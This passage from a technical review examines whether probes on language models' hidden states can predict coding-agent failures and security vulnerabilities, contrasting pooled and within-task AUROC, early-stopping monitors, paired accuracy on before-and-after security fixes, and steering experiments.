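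On SWE-bench Verified, more than 92% of the programs parse, and the probes could barely identify the ones that don't. On SWE-bench Pro, which covers several programming languages, the probes did almost as well at the first layer (0.76 for Laguna and 0.73 for Qwen3.6) as at the best layer. A first-layer hidden state has had little processing, so these probes may mostly have recognised the programming language. They also fell to 0.56 or lower on the benchmark they had not trained on.

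The probes for passing all tests transferred better. At the best layer, they scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on the other benchmark, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for probes trained and tested on the same benchmark. What these probes detect is therefore not specific to one set of tasks.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties a fixed number of steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro when the probe judged the current program. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about edits the agent hasn't made yet, and use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead this information extends.

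Because of how the programs are labelled, the probes' accuracy could have less interesting explanations. Every program in the data fails the task's tests until the agent's first edit, because the benchmarks use tests that the original program fails. A probe can therefore raise its AUROC by detecting whether the agent has started editing. The median run also contains only two edits, so the program 25 steps from now will often be the same as the current one. A task's difficulty doesn't change over 50 steps, so if the probes partly detect difficulty, their accuracy would level off above chance, as it does.

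### Two tasks, ten attempts each

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how well a score can predict failure from task difficulty alone. An agent tried two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A score could ignore what happens in each run and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

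Ten attempts failed and ten succeeded, so AUROC rests on 100 pairs:

| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

Two attempts at the same task get the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the AUROC over the 18 within-task pairs is exactly 0.500. The pooled AUROC over all 100 pairs is 0.900 because the score separates the tasks very well, but it can't be used to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

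In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In Laguna's 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, it is less than 0.07%. If the ranking of attempts at different tasks stayed the same, going from guesswork to perfection within each task would raise the pooled AUROC by about 0.0003. On 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, a score based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

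Di Cicco's experiment had one attempt per task, so w was zero. With more attempts, the probe's within-task AUROC would be 0.5, because the probe uses the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a task. The 0.881 measures how well the probe identifies tasks that Qwen3-4B can solve.

A probe that reads part of the answer could in principle do more. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested this using a seven-billion-parameter model's 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. A probe that read the hidden states of the answer's first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Its AUROC for comparing attempts at the same problem was 0.496, near chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

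Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained on differences between attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. In three of the 22 problems, all with few failures, the failed attempts stood out from the first few tokens. In two of these, they were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

### The re-test on agent runs

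Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same comparison for coding agents, using the SWE-bench Verified part of Silva and colleagues' data. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps, took the hidden state of the last token the model had written, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would solve the task. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and step, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen3.6, differed significantly from chance.

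For Laguna, a baseline classifier given only the number of tokens and steps so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's, but its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance. The pooled scores of these probes could therefore reflect something unrelated to the quality of the code.

The re-test has its own limits. The Laguna result is based on 142 tasks with both successes and failures, enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more but not one of 0.53. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, although the median run in the whole dataset is more than twice that length.

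More importantly, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from the first ten steps, when an agent may have changed little or nothing, whereas Silva and colleagues also decoded the state of the current program throughout the run. A probe could do that well even if nobody could foresee how the run would end. The re-test therefore doesn't undermine this finding, but it does weaken the claim about edits 25 steps ahead, which is closer to what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested.

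But the finding about the current program hasn't been shown to hold within a task either, because Silva and colleagues report only pooled AUROC. A fair test would compare attempts at the same task after the agent had made at least one edit. If the probe still ranked working programs above broken ones, neither the task's difficulty nor the stage of the run could explain the result.

Signs of failure can become clearer as a run goes on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the outcomes of the Llama 3 runs from visible behaviour, such as error messages and repeated commands. On the same set of runs, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after twenty steps.

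Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were also harder to predict in more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in more than capability, and these predictors did not use hidden states. Still, this pattern suggests that early-warning results from small models may not carry over to the agents that write most code today.

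### When stopping a run pays

Suppose an agent solves a certain task half the time, and a monitor that can't distinguish the task's successful runs from its failing ones stops a run. A fresh attempt also has a 50% chance of success, so the team has gained nothing and lost the tokens already used. Stopping runs helps only if the runs the monitor stops are less likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, by enough to make up for the lost tokens.

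Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor must be to help. They simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs, let them stop recorded Laguna runs after five steps, and counted how many tasks the agent solved within a fixed token budget. The agent already spent its tokens on the most promising tasks first. Adding a monitor helped only when its AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors they tested had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

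Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, came to a similar conclusion using only the visible text and actions from 147,002 runs, though the two studies share an author and one dataset. Within-task AUROC was about 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, even though agents had already run a test in nearly nine in ten runs in the main dataset. It rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going.

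They then replayed the runs with a rule that stopped some of them after 20,000 tokens and restarted them from scratch, within the same total budget. Letting the agent continue was better in 216 of 224 combinations of model, budget and threshold. Restarting tied in seven and gained less than 0.01 percentage points in the other. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the runs with below-median scores solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

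Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had more success on SWE-bench Verified in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Their monitor, a separate language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarm before step 20. They set its threshold so that it would wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens across four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it caught 30.5% of the failing runs, and 76% of the runs it stopped would have failed. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of that model's tokens, compared with the monitor's 20.4%.

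Some of this saving probably comes from giving up on hard tasks, and Wang and colleagues don't report within-task AUROC. But the monitor also seems to use what happens during the run. At a threshold that stopped 15% of successful runs, it caught 58% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, compared with 49% without the task description and 45% without the recent steps.

The response to an alarm made a large difference. With a looser threshold, which stopped 25% of successful runs, restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the new run the stopped run's edits as a patch that it could inspect, apply or ignore, the success rate rose to 71.8%, and token use was 44% higher than for a single ordinary run. A false alarm does much less damage when the agent can reuse its earlier work.

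The largest token savings come from hidden-state probes on tasks other than coding. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on TextCraft, where an agent crafts items from recipes, and WebShop, where it shops for a product that fits a description. A probe checked the agent after each of the first six steps. With thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish, it saved 25% to 60% of tokens, depending on the model and the task.

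Each additional check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of those runs continue but stop different ones, only 96% get past both. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds for all six checks together, so that the target applied to the whole run.

They also replaced the probe with a score based on visible signals, such as token probabilities, the number of tokens and error messages. On WebShop with the smallest model, at a target of 95%, the probe saved 42% of tokens, while the score based on visible signals saved 10%. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states can add useful information during a run, although the comparison did not include a monitor that reads the text, like the one Wang and colleagues built.

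These results are compatible with the coding studies. Ruan and colleagues used small models, whose failures tend to be easier to predict, and they report AUROC pooled across tasks. Their token savings would be real even if the probes only recognised hard tasks, but a check before the first step would then have saved more tokens.

### Choosing tasks and judging attempts

If a team used a score based on difficulty to flag every attempt at the harder of the two Django tasks, it would get nine true alarms and one false one, and miss only the single failure on the easy task. Precision and recall would both be 90%, which meets Google's limit for code review. The team could then give the hard task to a stronger model or have an experienced programmer read the agent's output. But the score can't help the team decide which of the ten attempts to merge, or whether to stop one in progress.

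For decisions about tasks, pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure, and probing the model on the prompt alone may be enough. Lugoloobi and colleagues used prompt-only probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ranked coding tasks for Qwen3.6 by how often Laguna had solved them, relative to the number of tokens they took. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved about 167 tasks in this order and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. A team with new tasks would not have those success rates or token counts in advance, so it would probably gain less.

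The goal of both experiments was to solve more tasks for less money, which means starting with the easy ones. A reviewer would reverse the ranking and start with the tasks most likely to go wrong, but neither study measured how many defects that would catch. Before building a probe for this purpose, a team should try ranking tasks by word frequencies and by its own record of which parts of the codebase give agents trouble. These methods don't need access to hidden states and may rank tasks nearly as well.

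Judging one particular attempt requires comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. A team can collect this evidence by running its agent several times on each of a few hundred tasks and keeping the tasks with mixed results. Many tasks will probably drop out, because agents tend to solve a task nearly every time or hardly ever. In the Laguna data, only 203 of 500 tasks had both a success and a failure in ten attempts.

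Even a complete run can be hard to judge. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the project's own fix, which no monitor would have, each agent's final edits overlapped. Among attempts at the same task, this overlap separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.62. Two attempts can change the same lines and differ only in whether the new code is correct, so a probe that reads the finished patch has to detect more than whether the agent edited the right place.

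## Probing for security flaws

A probe for bugs can be trained on test results, but many vulnerable programs pass every ordinary test. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) had three open-weight models write programs for CWEval, a benchmark that gives each task an ordinary test and a separate test for one particular vulnerability. Of the Python programs that passed the ordinary tests, 36% to 53% failed the security test, depending on the model. CWEval contains only security-sensitive tasks, so the share in everyday code would be lower.

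It is hard to say how much lower. Vulnerable code can make up as little as 0.1% of a real project. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) cites audits that found at least one weakness in 24 to 29% of Python and JavaScript snippets from AI assistants.

Since tests provide few labels, researchers mostly take them from security patches, with all the labelling errors that this involves.

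### A function before and after its fix

Suppose a programmer removes an SQL injection flaw from a line that looks up a user by name:

```python
# before the fix
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# after the fix
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The second version sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the query. Researchers label the old version vulnerable and the new one secure. A probe then gives each version a risk score. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher, and random guessing gives 50%.

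Both versions belong to the same project and do the same job, so a probe can't use the project or the job to tell them apart. But it may still learn to recognise typical repairs.

Some of the first probes of this kind used very little data. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained a separate linear probe for each of nine flaw types in the hand-labelled SVEN collection, with about 50 to 150 functions per type. The probes were more accurate than prompting, and most of the Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama models did no better than guessing when prompted, even with four worked examples and a description of the flaw. Because each hidden state has thousands of numbers and there are so few functions, some set of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Only accuracy on functions not used in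 training therefore counts as evidence.

LPASS (Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) applied linear probes to compressed models processing C and C++ code. According to Wiryadi, it also trained and tested on the same flaw types. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) classes both the work of Yu and colleagues and Khatri's *Probing the prefill* (2026) as evidence from toy datasets. These studies leave open whether a probe would recognise a type of flaw absent from its training data.

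### Flaws the probe has not seen before

Wiryadi tested this on Python code. The training functions came from SVEN and covered four types of flaw: path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder; command injection; cross-site scripting, which plants an attacker's script in a web page; and SQL injection. Five open-weight models read the functions as reviewers, and Wiryadi fitted one linear probe per model. No project appeared in both the training and test data.

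The trained probes then scored disclosed vulnerabilities from another collection, PatchEval. Of these, 234 were of types outside the four used in training, and 147 of those had been fixed by changing a single function. When a fix changed several functions, Wiryadi averaged their score differences. The first column of figures below comes from 152 SVEN functions, and the others come from PatchEval.

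| Reviewer model | AUROC, familiar types | Paired accuracy, familiar types | Paired accuracy, new types | Paired accuracy, new types, single-function fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

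All five probes did slightly better than chance on new types of flaw. The two Qwen models scored about ten points lower on new types than on familiar ones, and the others dropped by three points or less. High accuracy on familiar flaws did not predict the results on new ones. The two models with the highest AUROC did worst on the 147 single-function fixes, and the model with the lowest AUROC did best. This reversal may be due to chance, since each figure in the last column is uncertain by about eight points.

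Wiryadi doesn't report AUROC for the new types. It is probably no higher than the paired accuracy, since ranking a pair is usually easier.

### Compared with asking the same model

Wiryadi also asked each reviewer model whether the function contained a vulnerability, using three prompts: one without examples, one with a few worked examples, and one with instructions to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought). Wiryadi read the answer either from the word the model wrote, YES or NO, or from the probability of YES relative to NO. The relative probability can rank two versions of a function even if the model would write the same word for both.

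Depending on the model and prompt, the written answers were the same for the vulnerable function and its fixed version in 72 to 97% of cases, and correct for both in only 1 to 13%.

This comparison favours the probe, because the two versions in a pair can get the same yes-or-no answer but almost never get the same probe score. Applying a cut-off to the probe's scores also produces ties. When Lbath and Amini did this with their probe, both versions got the same label in 75 to 77% of pairs.

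The gap was much smaller when the probe's score was compared with the probability of YES, which is a fairer comparison. After chain-of-thought reasoning, that probability ranked 45 to 58% of the single-function pairs correctly. The probe did better for every model, by 3 to 16 percentage points, but its lead was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Its lead of nearly 14 points for Devstral-Small was not significant. The probe's lead over prompts without reasoning was significant for three of the five models when the prompt had no examples and for four when it had a few.

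On C and C++, Cichoń and Dmitruk found a much wider gap. They used several methods to rank the same 1,000 pairs with six open-weight models:

| Method | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written verdict, counting ties as coin tosses | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Word frequencies, no language model | 73% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

An activation oracle is a trained add-on that lets a language model answer questions about hidden states. Here it did no better than guessing. Its answers for the two versions barely differed, even when it was asked directly whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, which many of these fixes add.

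The probe beat the written verdict by at least 24 points, but it had trained on other pairs from the same collection, while the model giving the verdict had received only instructions. The word-frequency classifier, which had the same training as the probe but didn't use hidden states, beat the best written verdict by 16 points. A good part of the gap is therefore due to training on examples. It would be fairer to compare the probe with the same model after a little fine-tuning on the same pairs, but neither Wiryadi nor Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this.

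The probes' paired accuracy also varied little across 67 models, from 76 to 83%, although some of these models gave useful verdicts and others flagged nearly every function. If the probes depended on how well a model understands security, their accuracy would probably vary more. They may instead rely on features of the text that any language model represents.

Written verdicts can also depend on superficial features of the code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* reports that changing a metric, such as a measure of the code's size or structure, tends to shift a model's prediction by a corresponding amount. When a verdict and a probe score agree, both may reflect the same irrelevant property.

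### Why 88% and 0.65 can both be right

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) obtained the highest paired accuracy so far. They studied eight models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters reading C code, mainly 1,618 pairs of functions from before and after real security fixes. For each layer, they used the mean difference in activations between vulnerable and fixed functions as a direction. At most layers, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction in 87 to 88% of held-out pairs. Averages for groups of models were between 83 and 86%. Two other collections of C code gave similar results.

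But when a linear probe classified functions one at a time, its AUROC was at most about 0.65. A small nonlinear probe did no better.

A toy case with three functions shows how this can happen. Higher scores mean more risk.

| Function | Fixed version | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than its fix in every pair, so paired accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares each vulnerable version with all three fixed ones. The vulnerable A outscores only its own fix, the vulnerable B outscores the fixed A and B, and the vulnerable C outscores all three. Six of the nine comparisons are correct, so the AUROC is 0.67.

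No cut-off works well on these scores. A cut-off of 5.1 catches one of the three vulnerable functions with no false alarms. Lowering it to 1.1 catches all three but also flags two of the fixed versions. The flaw adds only 0.2 to a function's score, while the functions differ from one another by 2.0 or more for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

The same reasoning applies to larger samples. If the scores of vulnerable and fixed versions follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC depends only on d, the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. Paired accuracy also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two versions' scores:

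paired accuracy = Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

Paired accuracy equals AUROC when ρ = 0. As ρ approaches 1, the two versions' scores rise and fall together, so even a small difference between them is enough to rank nearly every pair correctly, while AUROC does not change. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.54, and if ρ is about 0.89, paired accuracy is 87 to 88%. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions that share most of their text.

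Melo and colleagues also found that functions likely differ so much from one another because hidden states mostly reflect what a function does. They trained probes to distinguish one type of flaw from another, using only vulnerable functions. The median AUROC over pairs of types was 0.88, far higher than for separating vulnerable code from sound code. Code that builds database queries looks different from code that copies memory, whether or not it contains a flaw.

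The relevant figure for judging a single new function is 0.65. If 0.1% of functions were vulnerable and the false positive rate were 1%, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct, assuming the bell curves.

### Scoring an edit against the code it replaces

Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction where a comparison is available. A proposed change to existing code comes with its own earlier version, so the check can compute

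shift = (h after − h before) · v

where v is the direction from fixed towards vulnerable code, scaled to length 1. A positive shift means that the edit moves the code towards the vulnerable side. In the toy case, turning the fixed A into the vulnerable A gives a shift of +0.2, the same as for B and C, so a single cut-off at 0.1 would catch all three.

The suggestion depends on what the direction measures. Melo and colleagues warn that it may partly track code changes in general, because each pair in their data contains one version from before an edit and one from after it. Checking this would require comparable pairs from edits unrelated to security, such as tidying up code. They found almost none for C and related languages, with 16 examples in one C++ collection.

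Other results give reason to take the warning seriously. The direction was about as accurate at the third layer, where the hidden state has had little processing, as at the twenty-third. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes fell to near chance when a fix removed code instead of adding it. An edit score with this weakness would tend to pass any edit that adds checks and flag harmless deletions.

Function length may also affect these results. In the main collection, vulnerable functions were on average 20% longer than their fixes, the opposite of the pattern in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data. Removing the effect of length left AUROC between 0.64 and 0.66, so length doesn't explain the weak result for isolated functions. Melo and colleagues don't report a length-corrected figure for the 87 to 88% result.

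Even a direction that tracks only security could raise many false alarms on real edits. In the paired test, exactly one version of each function is vulnerable, but most real edits neither introduce nor repair a vulnerability, and their scores will still shift slightly up or down. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 edits introduce a vulnerability, that 87% of these have a positive shift, and that half of the remaining edits do too. Flagging every positive shift would produce about 17 true alarms and 490 false ones. A higher cut-off would help if vulnerabilities caused larger shifts than ordinary edits, but most of the shifts in Melo and colleagues' pairs were close to zero.

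The method also needs an earlier version of the code, so it can't be used when an agent writes a new function. A team could test the idea by scoring every edit from a past month of its own history, including the harmless ones, and checking where the edits that later needed security fixes rank.

### A probe that reads the surrounding code

Isolated functions may be hard to classify because the necessary information is elsewhere in the project. Lbath and Amini built a detector, REVA, that supplies some of it. Its prompt contains the function, an AI-written description of how attackers could reach that part of the software, warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, the places that call the function, and related code from the same file. An open-weight model processes the prompt once without generating any text. REVA keeps only the hidden states of the function's tokens at four layers, and a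 small neural network learns how to weight the tokens and combines their hidden states into a risk score.

REVA judged each function separately in 435 test pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, and classified 58.9 to 60.0% of the functions correctly with three models. When asked directly for a verdict on the same prompt, the same models were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate, and so did little better than guessing. Here too, the probe was trained on thousands of pairs, whereas the prompted models had none.

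The context made very little difference. In validation tests with one of the models, giving the model only the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Lbath and Amini expect context to be more useful for flaws that involve several functions.

REVA's main advantages are speed and low cost. It takes about a second per function and costs $0.90 to $1.30 per thousand functions. VulTriage, a detector that calls the same models several times and reasons about the code, took 108 to 564 seconds per function and cost $9 to $61 per thousand. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two were about equally accurate, at 60.0% and 59.2%. With the other two models, REVA was more accurate by over five percentage points.

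REVA is as accurate as VulTriage but still raises too many false alarms to be useful for code review. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it caught 60% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 40% of the sound ones, so its recall was 1.5 times its false positive rate. To meet Google's limit when 10% of the code is defective, recall must be 81 times the false positive rate. Even if a quarter of the functions were vulnerable, as in the audits of AI-written snippets, two out of three alarms would be false. If 2% were vulnerable, REVA would raise 12 true alarms and 392 false ones per thousand functions.

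The false positive rate could be lower in practice, because every sound function in this test is the counterpart of a vulnerable one, and most of a project's code looks less suspicious. A stricter cut-off would also reduce false alarms, but Lbath and Amini don't report how many vulnerabilities REVA would then catch. Assuming bell curves, their figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. Melo and colleagues found almost the same value with older, smaller models, a simpler probe and no context.

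REVA's accuracy also fell from 66.2% in cross-validation to 60.0% on the test set, which contains newer code. Keeping whole projects out of the training data lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, so the drop was probably due more to the age of the code than to unfamiliar projects.

### Predicting a vulnerability from the prompt

All the probes described so far read finished code. Sternfeld and colleagues asked whether a vulnerability can be predicted before the model writes anything. They first showed that a tiny change to the prompt can cause one. In one CWEval task, DeepSeek-Coder 33B had to write a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. With the original instructions, the model's code checked that every file would stay inside the folder. When a typo changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the instructions, the model left out the check, so an archive could overwrite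 files elsewhere on the computer.

They repeated this systematically for tasks in five languages. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 variants, some with one wrong letter, some with three, and some with the whole token replaced by a similar one. The changes did more harm than good overall, especially for CodeLlama 70B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Changes near the middle of the prompt did the most damage.

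They then trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task. The probes used the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the resulting program would be both working and secure, and their average AUROC was about 0.70. Each probe compares variants of one task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this result.

That design also limits what the result means. A prompt of 100 to 146 tokens yields roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants, and Sternfeld and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of them. The other 20% contained changes to the same tokens, so the probe may have learned that typos in certain places tend to spoil the answer. A developer writing a new prompt has no such training data, and the probes were not tested on new tasks. Programs that didn't work also counted as failures, just as insecure ones did. Probes that predicted only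 whether the program worked had about the same AUROC, so the 0.70 may have little to do with security.

Accuracy varied by type of flaw. It was higher where the secure program has to validate or clean its input (mean AUROC 0.753) than where security depends on one choice, such as a strong encryption algorithm or a safe file permission (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Adding a check changes the structure of the function, so the model may settle on it early, but it can leave the choice of an algorithm until it reaches the algorithm's name. If so, a probe that reads hidden states during generation should do better on the second group, which would be a good test of the explanation.

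The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the 18 flaws into the two groups by hand after seeing their scores, which makes a significant result more likely than the p-value implies. The groups' scores also overlap. Weak use of the AES cipher, in the second group, had a higher AUROC (0.761) than XPath injection, in the first (0.640).

### Where the results disagree

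The four studies that probe finished code in enough detail to compare differ in language, flaw type and measure:

| Study | Code | Flaw types | Paired accuracy | Judging one function at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | Python | Four, all in training | 65–80% | AUROC 0.77–0.85 |
| Wiryadi | Python | New | 61–69% | Not reported |
| Melo and colleagues | C | Many | 83–88% | AUROC about 0.65 |
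| Cichoń and Dmitruk | C and C++ | Many | 81–82%, or 78% at similar length | Not reported |
| Lbath and Amini | C and C++ | Many | Not reported | 59–60% correct |

The two paired results on C and C++ agree with each other, and so do the two results for isolated functions. The low figures are therefore consistent with the high ones and come from a harder task.

Wiryadi's results fit less well. On isolated functions, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.85 in Python but only about 0.65 in C. The type of flaw could explain the difference. All four types in Wiryadi's training data involve unsafe input reaching a query, a command, a web page or a file path, and the fault is often visible in a single line. Many C vulnerabilities are memory errors, which can depend on how other code calls the function. But Wiryadi's test set was small, with each AUROC uncertain by about 0.06 to 0.08, and it came from the same collection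 as the training data.

On paired accuracy, the order is reversed, and C scores higher than Python. Wiryadi tested probes on a different collection from the one used to train them, while Melo and colleagues and Cichoń and Dmitruk trained and tested on the same collection. Patterns shared by the fixes in one collection, such as added code, would raise the C results more than Wiryadi's.

The results conflict most clearly on C code. Wiryadi's preliminary runs on flaw types found mostly in C and C++ scored at chance, whereas Melo and colleagues report a paired accuracy as high as 86 to 87% on C code from SVEN, the collection Wiryadi used for training. Wiryadi leaves open whether language, sample size or flaw type is responsible. If the preliminary runs measured isolated functions, part of the conflict disappears, but chance is still below 0.65.

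The studies also differ on how well a probe transfers to new types of flaw. Melo and colleagues fitted a direction on one family of flaws and tested it on others. Paired accuracy averaged 83.9%, a few points below the overall figure, but fell to 70 to 75% when injection flaws were involved. Wiryadi's probes on two Qwen models lost about ten points on new types. Every family consists of fixes, so a direction that partly measures code change would also transfer well between families. Good transfer within one collection is therefore weak evidence that a model represents danger in general.

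The studies agree more about which layers to probe. *SAGE* (2026) argues that the overall meaning of the code obscures signs of vulnerability in the final layer, and therefore reads the layers before it. The other studies support this. In Melo and colleagues' data, paired accuracy fell from 87–88% in the earlier layers to 70% at the last one, and Wiryadi's selection procedure never chose a final layer.

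*SAGE* also reads only the last token, arguing that averaging would smooth out brief signs of a flaw. Other results support using tokens from throughout the function instead. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, averaging over all tokens raised AUROC by 0.117 over the last token. Taking the highest values anywhere in the function or in a short stretch of it worked best for all five of Wiryadi's models. In REVA, learning which tokens to weight was 4.2 points more accurate than a plain average. Designers should therefore try methods that can pick out a few tokens anywhere in the function, since a vulnerability may occupy a single line.

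## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

If a probe ranks a faulty function as riskier than its corrected version, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the fault, but the model may never use that information. In the odd-numbers function, the last hidden state comes after the whole loop, so a probe there could detect the wrong starting position even if nothing in the model indicated a mistake when it wrote `range(1,`. Such a probe could still flag the fault, but steering along its direction might have no effect.

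### Control labels, removal and steering

Control labels test whether a probe's accuracy is evidence about the model. The simplest are shuffled labels, on which the probe should do no better than chance. A stricter control gives each type of program an arbitrary but fixed label, such as "red" for programs that sort a list and "blue" for programs that parse a date. If the probe learns the colours as easily as it learns correctness, its accuracy may reflect the probe's flexibility more than anything the model has computed.

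Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used both shuffled labels and a control for style. They studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in difficulty. At the best layer, linear probes on six models reached within-task AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. On one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, they also made tiny edits to programs, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and checked whether a probe could tell edited programs that passed the tests from those that failed. The AUROC was 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another, so differences in style can't explain the whole result.

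The tests on agent runs included two ordinary left-to-right models. Qwen3-Coder reached 0.70, but GLM-4.5-Air reached only 0.56, which was much closer to its result with shuffled labels.

The model's own confidence did about as well as the probes. On DiffuCoder's attempts, the probe scored 0.842, and a measure based on the spread of the model's token probabilities scored 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder's attempts, the probe scored 0.677, and the probability the model gave the program scored 0.703. The probe's figures are slightly inflated because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data. In Ribeiro and Devanbu's four-candidate test, token probabilities did far worse than guessing, but those candidates came from different authors. When one model writes all the attempts, its confidence is a baseline that a probe has to beat.

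Controls like these can't show that the model uses the information. For that, researchers have to change the hidden state. If v is a direction of length 1, they can remove it or add to it:

removal: h′ = h − (h · v) v

steering: h′ = h + α v

After v is removed, the hidden state no longer varies along it, so later layers can't use information stored only there. If the code stays as good as before, the model didn't depend on that information. Steering tests whether adding or subtracting the direction changes the output, and α sets how much is added or subtracted.

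Researchers can't tell from the probe's score whether steering worked, so they have to test the resulting code. In the three-number example near the start, the hidden state (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the weights (0.4, −0.5, 0.3) gave a score of 0.4, enough to flag the program. Subtracting the weights from the hidden state lowers the score by w · w = 0.5, to −0.1, which removes the flag before the model has written any different tokens.

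### Accurate heads and influential heads

The part of a model where a probe best detects code defects may be a poor place to intervene. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ranked the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, using secure and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written for the same prompts.

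One ranking used the accuracy of a linear probe on each head's output. The other measured influence. They set a head's output to zero and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for the secure program:

preference = log-probability per token of the secure program − log-probability per token of the vulnerable one

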